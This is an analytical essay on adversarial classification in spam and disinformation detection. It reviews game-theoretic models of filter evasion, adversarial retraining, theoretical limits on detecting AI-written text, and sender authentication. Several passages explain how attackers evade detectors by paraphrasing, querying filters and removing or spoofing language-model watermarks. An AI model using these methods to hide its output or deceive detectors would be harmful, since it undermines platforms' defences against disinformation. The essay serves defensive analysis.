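### A spammer who counts the cost

The model that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004 centres on the idea that evasion should have a drawback for the opponent. In their game, Classifier labels each message as spam or legitimate, while Adversary can alter spam before sending it but has no control over legitimate mail. Every alteration has a drawback for Adversary, such as expense or a weaker sales pitch, and every spam message that gets through brings a gain.

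Adversary begins by finding the cheapest set of changes that would get a message past the filter. If *x* is the original message and *x′* is this cheapest disguise, Adversary makes the changes only when

W(x, x′) < ΔU<sub>A</sub>,

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU<sub>A</sub> is the gain from getting through instead of being caught. Otherwise it sends the message as it is.

In the simplest version, Adversary (the spammer) can only add words. Each word costs one unit, and getting through is worth 20. The filter is naive Bayes, so each word adds to or subtracts from the message's log odds of being spam. Suppose a message scores 12 above the threshold and the most innocent words each subtract 1.5. Eight words will get it through, for a profit of 20 − 8 = 12. A message that scores 45 above the threshold would need thirty words, for a loss of 10, so the spammer sends it unaltered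 and the filter catches it.

Classifier's mistakes also carry penalties. In one set of experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave it 1 point for each correct label, −1 for missing a spam message and −10 for flagging a legitimate one. Under this scoring, Classifier should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. If the penalty for flagging a legitimate message is 1,000 points, the required odds rise to about 500 to 1.

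The adversary-aware classifier starts from the message that arrived and works backwards. It calculates which spam messages Adversary would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P<sub>A</sub>(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum covers every original *x* that Adversary would send as *x′*. If Adversary would have sent *x′* itself without changes, the sum includes that too. The method works because a spammer who pays for each word will not add more than necessary. Take away any one of the added words and the message would go back over the threshold. A message that only just passes, thanks to a few conspicuously innocent words, therefore becomes suspicious.

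Dalvi and colleagues tested an adversary-aware classifier on Ling-Spam, a dataset based on a linguists' mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. Once the adversary could add words to them, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware classifier missed 93.

They also tested two other ways of altering messages. In one, Adversary could add up to 200 characters, with a penalty for each character. In the other, it could replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database, with a penalty of one unit per replacement. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each classifier missed after Adversary had adapted, with the false alarm penalty set at 10.

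| What Adversary could do | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add characters, within a limit | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Of the three tests, the synonym test most closely resembles rewriting a false claim in new words. The adversary-aware classifier recovered much of what naive Bayes had lost but still missed about a third of the spam.

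These results are impressive, but the spammer in them was a program that followed exactly the rule the classifier was designed to counter. They show how well the method works when the defender has guessed the opponent's behaviour correctly. Naive Bayes had wrongly flagged two legitimate messages, while the adversary-aware classifier flagged none in the word-adding test. According to Dalvi and colleagues, this is because a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is probably legitimate. If that assumption is wrong, the classifier could let undisguised spam through.

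A spammer could therefore beat the adversary-aware classifier by sending spam unaltered. Naive Bayes had caught 387 of the original messages, and the word-adding test showed that Adversary could disguise every one of them. The formula therefore gives zero probability to a spammer sending any of those messages unaltered, so the classifier would let them through. A defender could run the ordinary filter alongside the new one, but that would bring back the two false alarms.

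Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that both players know all of each other's costs and gains, and that Adversary knows the filter's word probabilities. The second assumption makes the defender's task harder than it is in practice, since real platforms try to keep their models secret. The first makes it easier, because a real defender can misjudge the gains. If the gain from getting through is 40 and the defender believes it is 20, some messages that the defender thinks are not worth disguising will arrive in disguise. An email provider could at least estimate what a spammer earned from a sale, but estimating what a post is worth to a government is much harder. The model also assumes that nobody has tampered with the original training data, which rules out poisoning.

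Dalvi and colleagues also tested natural drift by training both classifiers on Ling-Spam and running them on a different collection of 1,431 emails. The results were only marginally worse than when they trained on the second collection itself. The classifiers seem to have held up much better than the Ling-Spam filter that Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested on later mail. But the legitimate messages in the second collection were about conferences and jobs, which a linguists' mailing list also covers, so there may not have been much drift.

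### What happens when both sides keep playing

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue after each side had adapted once. After each round, the adversary trained a naive Bayes model on the current classifier's decisions and worked out how to beat that model. The classifier then adapted to the new disguises. In every round, the adversary-aware classifier did better than plain naive Bayes would have.

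The two sides never settled, however. With the false alarm penalty at 1,000, Classifier's average score alternated between two values, because Adversary could only add words and always chose the ones that looked most innocent. Once those words had appeared in a lot of spam, the next model counted them as signs of spam, so Adversary switched to others. The first words then looked innocent again, and Adversary went back to them.

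This result counts against hopes of a permanent solution, but it is consistent with the view that detectors can keep up, since a detector whose performance moves between two tolerable levels is doing so. It is a better argument against retraining only on the newest data, because each new model lost what the previous one had learned. Guerra and colleagues suspected that the 2009 SpamAssassin release had a similar weakness.

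The experiment also made things easier for Classifier. Adversary treated its opponent as naive Bayes throughout, even though it faced a more complicated classifier. Dalvi and colleagues defend this by showing that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the classifier it imitated. That answers the objection that Adversary was training against a weak substitute, but it does not show what a spammer would have achieved by planning against the adversary-aware method itself. They leave that to future work.

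### When the contest reaches a stable outcome

In game theory, an outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that a Nash equilibrium always exists in a special case of their game, where every alteration to a message either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. But the players would need to know the probability of every possible message to find it, and in practice neither does.

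*A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, looks for the point where the contest between adversary and defender ends. In its game, the adversary chooses how to alter its items, and the defender sees the choice and builds the best classifier against it. The adversary anticipates this and picks the alteration that will benefit it most after the defender responds. This is retraining under ideal conditions, since the defender responds immediately and as well as possible.

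The simulation used artificial data with six measured features. The adversary scored 1 point for each harmful item that got through, minus a penalty that grew with the size of the alteration. When false alarms and misses counted equally, about 19% of the harmful items got through if the adversary changed nothing, and about 50% if alterations carried no penalty. When a false alarm counted ten times as much as a miss, the share rose from 61% without alterations to 98% with unpenalized ones. The adversary could not imitate legitimate items perfectly, but it could come close enough that catching its items would have meant flagging too many legitimate ones.

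Even a modest penalty for evasion changed the result. When false alarms and misses counted equally, the adversary gained an average of 0.204 per item, compared with 0.193 if it altered nothing, so evasion brought little benefit. The data are artificial and the search covered only a limited set of alterations, so the exact figures mean little outside the simulation, but the overall pattern is more useful. Quick retraining contained the adversary when evasion carried a large enough penalty and failed when it carried none, so whether detectors can keep up depends at least as much on that penalty as on how fast the defender retrains.

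Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) also want to make each effective interaction more expensive for the adversary, but they don't accept that retrained content filters are the best way to do it. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, they give content moderation a lower priority than detecting coordination, verifying identities in risky settings and slowing mass engagement.

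Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that the 2004 model lets each player adapt only once. In their own game, the attacker picks a pattern of behaviour and the defender picks a classifier at the same time, while ordinary users behave as usual. Because the number of possible choices is finite, an equilibrium must exist, but in most cases of interest it requires both sides to choose partly at random. If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it. The defender would then lower the threshold, and the attacker would move again. This makes the alternation in the 2004 experiment less surprising, since both players there followed fixed rules.

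Suppose an attacker can strike a target up to 100 times, gains 1 from each strike, and loses 120 if detected. The defender's best random mixture gives each threshold in the relevant range a probability of 1/120. Each extra strike then raises the chance of detection by 1/120, so the extra expected loss of 120 × 1/120 cancels the extra gain of 1.

The attacker's best mixture imitates ordinary users, but only in the patterns of behaviour that pay best. Over most of that range, the attacker chooses a pattern with reward *r* with probability

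α(r) = ((1 − p) / p) × (c<sub>fa</sub> / c<sub>d</sub>) × P<sub>N</sub>(r),

where *p* is the chance that a given user is an attacker, c<sub>fa</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, c<sub>d</sub> is the cost of detection and P<sub>N</sub>(r) is how often ordinary users behave that way. Dritsoula and colleagues use p = 0.2, c<sub>fa</sub> = 140 and c<sub>d</sub> = 120, which makes the multiplier about 4.67. Among 1,000 users, 800 are then ordinary and 200 are attackers. If 1% of ordinary users show some pattern, so do 4.67% of attackers, or 8 people and about 9.3 people. Flagging them all would cost 8 × 140 = 1,120 in false alarms and gain 9.3 × 120, which is also about 1,120. The defender has no reason to prefer flagging this pattern to ignoring it.

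Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model does not suit email spam, because a filtered message never reaches the reader and earns the spammer nothing. They think it suits fake news, because the publisher gets attention and advertising money before anyone classifies the story, and loses credibility or the chance to post again if the story is detected. An accurate detector can therefore still fail to deter the publisher. In their model, when the attacker gains far more from each strike than it loses by being detected, it strikes as often as possible, even though the defender catches it every time. An operator who can replace a banned account for almost nothing may be in that position.

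They also tested how much secrecy helps the defender, using a small example with six possible attacks. The defender began with one feature, the number of times a user visited a valuable server, and then secretly added a second. Its payoff rose until the attacker found out about the change, and then fell. Once both sides knew about both features and had fully adjusted, the defender had lost most of the gain but was still better off than with one feature. Secrecy therefore helps only temporarily, and a platform that relies on it needs a supply of new features.

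Unlike the 2004 classifier, the defender's random mixture in an equilibrium of this kind limits its losses whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker does nothing clever. But randomizing means that two accounts that behave identically could receive different treatment, which a platform would find hard to explain to their owners. The model also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and that there is only one type of strategic attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the game would change significantly with two or more types, and a large platform faces commercial spammers and several governments at once.

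### Training against simulated evasion

Most builders of detectors do not solve for an equilibrium. They use adversarial training, which means attacking their own detector and teaching it from the results. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, set out a version that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the original labelled data.
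2. For each harmful item, use an attack program to look for an altered version that would evade this classifier at an acceptable cost.
3. Add the new altered versions to the training data, still labelled as harmful.
4. Train again, and repeat until the attack program produces nothing new.

In their experiments on spam and handwritten digits, the retraining process usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Unlike Classifier in the repeated game, this process retains every disguise it has encountered, so an old disguise won't work again just because the detector no longer accounts for it.

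Li and colleagues prove that when retraining stops, the classifier's error against the attack program on the original items would be no higher than its total error on the enlarged training set. This guarantee no longer holds if the defender deletes or reweights old disguises to keep the data balanced. It also covers only the attack program used in training, and a real opponent may find a better disguise.

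To apply this to disinformation, a developer could start with posts that fact-checkers have judged false and have a language model rewrite each one until the detector's score drops below the threshold. The developer would then add the rewritten posts to the training data with their original labels. The aim is to make the detector rely less on wording and more on features that survive the rewriting. Developers could do the same for account behavior by simulating operators who change their posting times or spread their activity over more accounts.

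Retraining on rewritten examples is harder for disinformation than for spam. An advertisement with twenty extra words is still an advertisement, but a small change can make a false claim true. If the language model turns "the vaccine causes infertility" into "some people fear that the vaccine causes infertility", the old label may be wrong, and training on it would teach the detector to flag accurate reporting. Somebody has to check that the rewritten posts still make the false claim. Developers would also need to rewrite true posts in the same way, or the detector could learn to treat a language model's style as a sign of falsehood.

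How much an attacker gives up by evading a detector is also difficult to model. Li and colleagues assume that this loss grows with the distance between the original item's features and the altered ones. That is reasonable when every change weakens a sales pitch. But a good paraphrase can change nearly every word of a false story without making it less persuasive, so a detector trained on the assumption that large changes bring large losses could be unprepared for the attack that gives up the least.

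## The view that detectors lose ground as imitation improves

Some researchers expect content-based detectors to fail eventually. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls the detection of AI-written text a "transient phenomenon" that works only until language models write enough like people. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, predict that operators will optimise their content to get past any fixed classifier.

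Two independent arguments support this view. One is that an opponent who can see a detector's verdicts can learn enough to evade it, even if language models never improve. The other is that machine-made text is becoming so similar to human text that there will soon be little difference left to detect.

### What an opponent can learn from verdicts

In the 2004 game between Classifier and Adversary, the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could achieve by experiment. Their spammer can guess which words the filter uses, but does not know how much weight each one has. He has one spam message that the filter blocks, one legitimate message that it lets through, and a test account behind the filter, to which he can send any message and see whether it arrives. He wants to get his spam through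 while changing as few words as possible.

Lowd and Meek's main results are for linear filters, which add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total is above a threshold. Naive Bayes is one such filter. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into his spam one word at a time, undoing any change that gets the message blocked. He ends up with his spam plus a set of alterations that seem necessary to get it past the filter. He then tries to replace any two of these alterations with a single new one, and stops when no such swap gets through.

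Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure never ends with more than twice as many alterations as the best possible disguise. Suppose the best disguise alters 10 words and the spammer's current one alters 25. At least one alteration in the best disguise must then lower the score by more than some pair of the spammer's alterations combined. He could still swap that pair for the single alteration, so the procedure would not have ended. The number of test messages also stays manageable because it grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of words.

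The spammer learns little about the filter while evading it. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The spammer can therefore defeat a filter he has no practical way of reconstructing, so keeping the weights secret protects the defender less than one might hope.

To test this on real mail, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The simulated spammer knew only a list of ordinary English words. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and it never needed more than 50% more. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median disguise changed 10 to 34 words, and the median number of test messages was about 9,000 to 261,000. Between 16% and 28% of runs failed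 at the start because the spammer found no word that changed the filter's verdict, although Lowd and Meek think a real spammer would try again with a different pair of messages.

A spammer needed a test account or a trick like the tracking pixel to get this feedback. On a public platform, anyone who posts can see whether the post is still up and how many people have reacted to it. Loth and colleagues expect AI agents to use such engagement figures to refine an operation's content without human help. Their evidence is a system of cooperating agents that other researchers built for defence, which shows that such an operation is feasible but doesn't show that anyone is running one.

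Nine thousand test posts from one account would attract attention, but an operator with 300 accounts would need only 30 from each. A platform can also mislead the operator, as Facebook did when it left phishers' messages visible only to the phishers. The operator can then check from a second account, which the platform has to link to the first. Engagement figures are a noisy signal in any case, since a post may get few reactions simply for being dull. Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer always received a clear yes or no, and left open how well the method would work with less reliable answers.

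Lowd and Meek also left open what happens if the defender keeps retraining the filter, and the optimists' case depends heavily on the answer. If an operator needs a month to run 9,000 tests and the platform retrains every week, his tests will be spread across several different detectors. But if last week's disguise still almost works, he can repair it with far fewer tests than he needed to find it. Retraining therefore helps the defender most when it changes which features the detector relies on. The theorem's guarantee to the attacker also covers only linear filters, and most current detectors are neural networks.

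### How similarity limits detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put the argument about imitation into mathematical form. Their paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They treat human writers and a language model as two sources that produce each possible text with some probability. The total variation distance between the sources, or TV, is

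TV = ½ Σ |P<sub>M</sub>(x) − P<sub>H</sub>(x)|,

where P<sub>M</sub>(x) and P<sub>H</sub>(x) are the probabilities that the model and the human writers produce text *x*, and the sum covers all possible texts. TV is 0 if the model produces every text exactly as often as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose only three posts were possible, and people wrote them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time while the model wrote them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV is half the total, or 0.2. A detector can do no better than to flag only the third post. Its detection rate (here, the share of machine-made texts it flags) is then 40%, and its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts it flags) is 20%. The gap between the two rates is also 0.2, because TV is always the largest gap any detector can achieve.

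AUROC is another name for AUC, here the chance that a detector scores a random machine-made text above a random human one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Since the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, averaging the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if half of the texts are machine-made, even a perfect statistician who knew both sets of probabilities would misclassify a share of (1 − TV)/2. The table shows what these formulas imply.

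| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible error rate, with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

The third column matters most to a platform that has to protect legitimate posts. At a TV of 0.2, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.68 would miss at least 79% of machine-made posts if it could wrongly flag only 1% of human ones. Improving the detector cannot change these limits, because they follow from how much the two sources overlap.

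The formula is standard mathematics, but the pessimistic forecast also requires TV to shrink as models improve, and the evidence for this is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues could not measure TV directly for real text because there are too many possible texts. In one experiment, they trained small networks on artificial sequences of three symbols and found that larger networks came closer to the true probabilities. In another, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each word belonged to. Larger models had a lower TV by this measure, but the measure ignores nearly everything a detector could use.

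Progress may not necessarily reduce TV. Developers now train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which need not make their prose more like ordinary human writing, so a model can become much more capable while keeping a recognisable style.

However, an influence operation can change the style of its text to make detection harder. The bound holds for any two sources of text, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an adversary could train a model to imitate a particular group of people. It could also run a recognisable model's output through a paraphrasing program, which sharply reduced detection in their tests with only a slight loss of quality. The forecast that detectors will lose ground is therefore more convincing for a determined opponent than for AI text in general.

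Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a stricter limit from the fact that people write differently from one another. If a share π of human writers have a style within a distance δ of the model's, then a detector that catches a share β of machine-made texts must have an average false positive rate of at least

π × (β − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of the model's style and the detector catches 80% of machine-made essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of honest essays. If a university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-made essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

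This is most likely to harm people whose writing is plain or formulaic, such as those writing in a second language. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. An influence operation could imitate such writers, and the platform would then have to either miss the operation's posts or flag real people's posts too. Garland's limit would apply even if models stopped improving today, so it supports the claim that detectors are limited more than the claim that they will get steadily worse.

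### Judging many texts together

These limits apply to a detector that sees one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a platform often has many. Someone investigating a suspected bot on Twitter, for instance, can read everything the account has posted. Small differences accumulate, just as a slightly biased coin becomes easy to recognise after enough tosses. If the TV for a single text is above 0, the TV for a collection of independent texts from the same source approaches 1 as the collection grows.

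The number of texts the best possible detector needs is on the order of

n = (1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε)),

where δ is the TV for a single text and ε is the AUROC we want. For a δ of 0.1, one text allows an AUROC of at most 0.595. To reach 0.95, the formula gives 100 × 3.0, or about 300 texts. This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. If δ fell to 0.05, the number would rise fourfold, to about 1,200.

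Chakraborty and colleagues also report that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts at a time instead of one. If the scores for human and machine-made texts followed bell curves of equal width, adding a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 81%, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the way they built the pairs. But the principle doesn't depend on this experiment, and Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the sources become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence can make up for it.

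An influence operation's texts may not be independent. Three hundred versions of one script contain much less information than 300 unrelated posts, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more texts when they depend on each other. The account may also mix machine-made posts with human ones. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the analysis to longer texts that are partly human-like. In its proof, the difference a detector can use shrinks in proportion to the human-like share, so a half-human text must be about four times as long to give the same assurance.

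The operator can also keep reducing the difference. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated paraphrasing guided by samples of human writing can bring TV as close to zero as desired, if the process can move freely enough between phrasings and leaves human writing largely unchanged. If paraphrasing cut TV from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of texts in the example above would rise from 300 to 30,000. The proof does not show that today's paraphrasing tools meet its conditions.

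The platform also has to know which texts come from the same source. That is easy if one account posts 300 times. If 300 accounts post once each, the platform must first link them, for example by their timing or connections. By then it has probably found the operation through sender signals, and it may no longer matter whether a machine wrote the posts.

### Watermarks

A developer can make a model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists at each step, and the model chooses words from one list more often than chance would explain. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting those words. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their limit may be close to 1 for watermarked text, because the watermark is designed to increase the distance between machine and human text.

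*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking for a watermark works much better than judging style. Human writers do not know the watermark's key, so their text is unrelated to it, even if it reads like a machine's. A detector can therefore keep its false positive rate low for every human writer, which removes the problem Garland identified.

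He and colleagues also show that predictable text is harder to watermark. If the watermark may not alter how often the model produces each text, the lowest possible share of missed texts is

Σ max(P<sub>M</sub>(x) − α, 0),

where α is the highest false positive rate that the defender will accept. Suppose α is 1% and the model has 50 equally likely answers to a prompt. Each has a probability of 0.02, which is 0.01 above α, so the detector must miss at least 50 × 0.01, or half of them. With 100 equally likely answers, it need not miss any. An article has vastly more possible versions than that, but a slogan or a two-word reply may have fewer.

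An opponent can also try to remove the watermark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) examines watermarks that hide a string of bits in the output. It proves that none can reliably survive an opponent who can change more than half of the bits, but that some designs can survive independent changes to any smaller share. According to the paper, removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits. Paraphrasing programs make such edits easily, though, and Sadasivan and colleagues used one to cut the detection rate for a well-known watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%.

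The same team showed that an attacker can learn a watermark's pattern by querying the model many times, much as the spammer in Lowd and Meek's study queried a filter. The attacker can then write text by hand that the detector flags as the model's. A disinformation operation could use this to discredit genuine posts by making them look machine-made.

A watermark is also useful only if the opponent uses a model that has one. Sadasivan and colleagues note that every major model would need a watermark to prevent misuse, because otherwise an adversary could switch to an unwatermarked one. A state can run its own model and leave the watermark out. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't do this as easily, so a watermark might identify mostly honest people.

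### When honest people write with AI

These limits all concern the difference between machine-made and human text, but the bound holds for any pair of sources, so it also applies to true and false text. If we leave aside ambiguous statements and fix the date and context, no claim is both true and false. The two sources therefore do not overlap, so TV is 1 and the bound permits a perfect detector, but that detector would have to know the facts. In style alone, true and false text overlap heavily, and language models that rewrite rumours increase the overlap. The argument from imitation is therefore a serious objection to classifiers that judge by style, but a much weaker one to systems that check claims against good evidence.

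Machine-text detectors make mistakes, and this matters more because a machine-made label is not a good sign of disinformation. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) examined English-language news articles about American elections from 2023. Their combination of two detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as machine-made. Used to find fake news, it would have had a detection rate barely above its false positive rate.

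Those figures are three years old, and the shares are probably higher now. The figures are also uncertain, because the same combination wrongly flagged between 0.25% and 5.8% of texts known to be human-written, depending on the collection. False alarms could account for much of both shares.

A more accurate detector would not necessarily help. Suppose an operation writes 80% of its posts with a language model, honest users write 4% of theirs that way, and a platform has a flawless detector of machine-made text. A flag then multiplies the odds that a post belongs to the operation by 80/4, or 20. If honest use rises to 40%, a flag only doubles those odds, and if it reaches 80%, a flag does not change them. The flag loses its value because honest users have changed how they write, even though the detector is as accurate as before and the operation has not tried to evade it.

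The label "machine-made" also becomes unclear when people and models write together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures for Schnell's paper and drafted parts of it. Schnell then rewrote most sections, sometimes with AI help on the language. The paper is machine-made if any contribution from a model counts, but perhaps not if most of the final words must come from one. Two detectors trained on these different definitions could each be very accurate on their own test data and still classify this paper differently. They would also disagree about a propagandist's own lies if a chatbot had corrected the grammar.

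## The view that sender checks and enforcement contained spam

Mike Hearn, who worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team for about four and a half years, gives little of the credit for beating spammers to filters that judged the wording of messages. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, a message to a mailing list, Hearn (2014) recalls that Gmail matched text patterns only as a last resort. Spammers could evade a pattern by randomizing their wording, and a pattern could also block legitimate mail. Gmail once threw away the mail of an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina because her first and last names together contain "viagra".

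Hearn's explanation is largely economic. Spammers can change their wording for almost nothing, but they have to pay for new internet addresses, domain names and accounts. If this is why spam became tolerable, disinformation detectors that analyse the content of posts copy the less important half of the defence against spam.

### What spammers had to pay to replace

Every computer that sends email has an IP address, a number that the receiving server can see. Organisations such as Spamhaus published blocklists of addresses that had sent spam, so email providers could refuse mail from them. Spammers then turned to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, mostly in people's homes. Defenders responded by blocklisting whole ranges of home IP addresses, since home computers should not deliver mail directly. Hearn says that botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but that it was the easiest kind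 to filter.

Gmail also gave senders reputation scores from 0 to 100. If a domain had a score of 70, about 30% of its mail was spam. Scores changed when users reported spam or moved messages out of the spam folder, and the filter's own classifications had a small effect too. Gmail later scored other features, such as the domains in a message's links, and let bad reputations spread between them. If a link with a bad reputation appeared in mail from an unknown IP address, the address got a bad reputation as well. A spammer who replaced everything except one link could therefore lose all his new addresses and domains at once.

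Links were especially useful for filtering because a spammer with something to sell has to lead people to a shop. When filters blocked the links, spammers broke them up and asked readers to put them back together, but many readers couldn't or wouldn't. Spammers then registered random domains in bulk, and later hid behind blog hosts and link shorteners with good reputations.

Spammers also sent spam from Gmail accounts, because other providers could hardly block Google. Between 2006 and 2010, the team spent much of its effort trying to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Hearn measures the result by the black-market price of 1,000 Gmail accounts, which roughly quadrupled from about $25. This is a better measure than most in the field because it shows what the defence cost the attackers, whereas a count of blocked accounts leaves out the ones that got through. Hearn doubted that the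 price could go much higher, because websites used phone numbers to check suspicious sign-ups, and at that price it was profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk. From 2010 some spammers broke into real people's accounts instead, and Gmail needed about two and a half more years to get that under control.

Hearn was describing his own team's success from memory, and he doesn't claim that content was irrelevant. The links were in the body of the message, and the reputations depended on users who had read their mail. His account supports the narrower claim that filters did best with features that spammers had to pay to change, wherever in the message they appeared. This fits Guerra and colleagues' finding that half of the ten most persistent features of spam concerned how a computer greets a mail server.

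Content filters have also improved since then. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that a language model Google trained on phishing, malware and spam blocks 20% more spam than Gmail did before. Wen is a Google manager promoting Gmail, and he doesn't say which signals the model uses, but a language model presumably reads the text.

### Tying a message to a domain

A domain's reputation is of little use if anyone can send email under its name. Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line, and three standards now make this harder.

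Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that the domain's server signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

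Neither standard protects the address the reader sees. A spammer could put bank.example in the "From" line and pass SPF for attacker.example, a domain that appears only in the technical part of the message. DMARC closes this gap by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

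A spammer can still register bank-alerts.example and pass all three checks. When an earlier standard called Sender ID appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. Authentication only establishes which domain is responsible for a message, so the receiver has to decide whether to trust that domain.

Google and Yahoo made authentication much harder to avoid in 2024. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders have to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below Google's limit of 0.3%. Yahoo adopted similar rules without a fixed volume threshold, and its product director, quoted by Mailgun, warned that a sender of 4,999 messages would still have to comply. Google tightened enforcement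 in November 2025, and non-compliant messages now face temporary or permanent rejection, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

The best-known results come from Google. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a blog post by Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google figures of 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024. An earlier requirement, which Kumaran describes, had already cut such messages by 75%.

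These figures measure unauthenticated mail, which is not the same as spam. The total falls when a shop corrects its settings as well as when a spammer gives up. Even if all 265 billion messages had been spam, they would come to about 0.7 billion a day, while Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023. Wen also says that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, which is closer to a result they would notice. But Gmail had introduced its new language model in the same year, so we can't tell how much the sender rules contributed to the fall.

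Adoption depends heavily on what the rules require. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national email security policies, describes a 2017 order that required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC and tell receivers to reject messages that fail. The share of agencies' domains using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. Google asked bulk senders only to have a DMARC record, and many did no more than that. Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, found that only 46.9% of the domains with a record fully enforce DMARC. The most common record, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, specifies no action on messages that fail.

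### Cutting off hosts and banks

The most dramatic evidence for enforcement comes from November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian web host that housed servers controlling several of the largest botnets. Estimates of the immediate fall in worldwide spam range from about half to about three-quarters, without any improvement in filters. But botnet operators found other hosts, and spam returned to roughly its old volume within about four months.

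Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. They followed the links in spam to online shops and bought goods to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A shop could get a new domain in minutes, but finding a new bank took far more time and money.

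That study identified a bottleneck but did not test what would happen if it were closed. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) followed the sellers' banking relationships over two years, while brand owners and card networks were getting accounts shut down. The shutdowns disrupted sales, and sellers adapted by changing banks and screening their customers for investigators. This suggests that the payment bottleneck was a real weakness, but that exploiting it required continued pressure.

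In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Plice, Pavlov and Melville (2009) contend that better filters lead spammers to send more. Spammers compete for limited attention. A filter blocks some of each spammer's messages, but it also removes competing spam from the inbox, so the messages that arrive are worth more. Since almost anyone can become a spammer, new ones join until the average spammer makes no profit.

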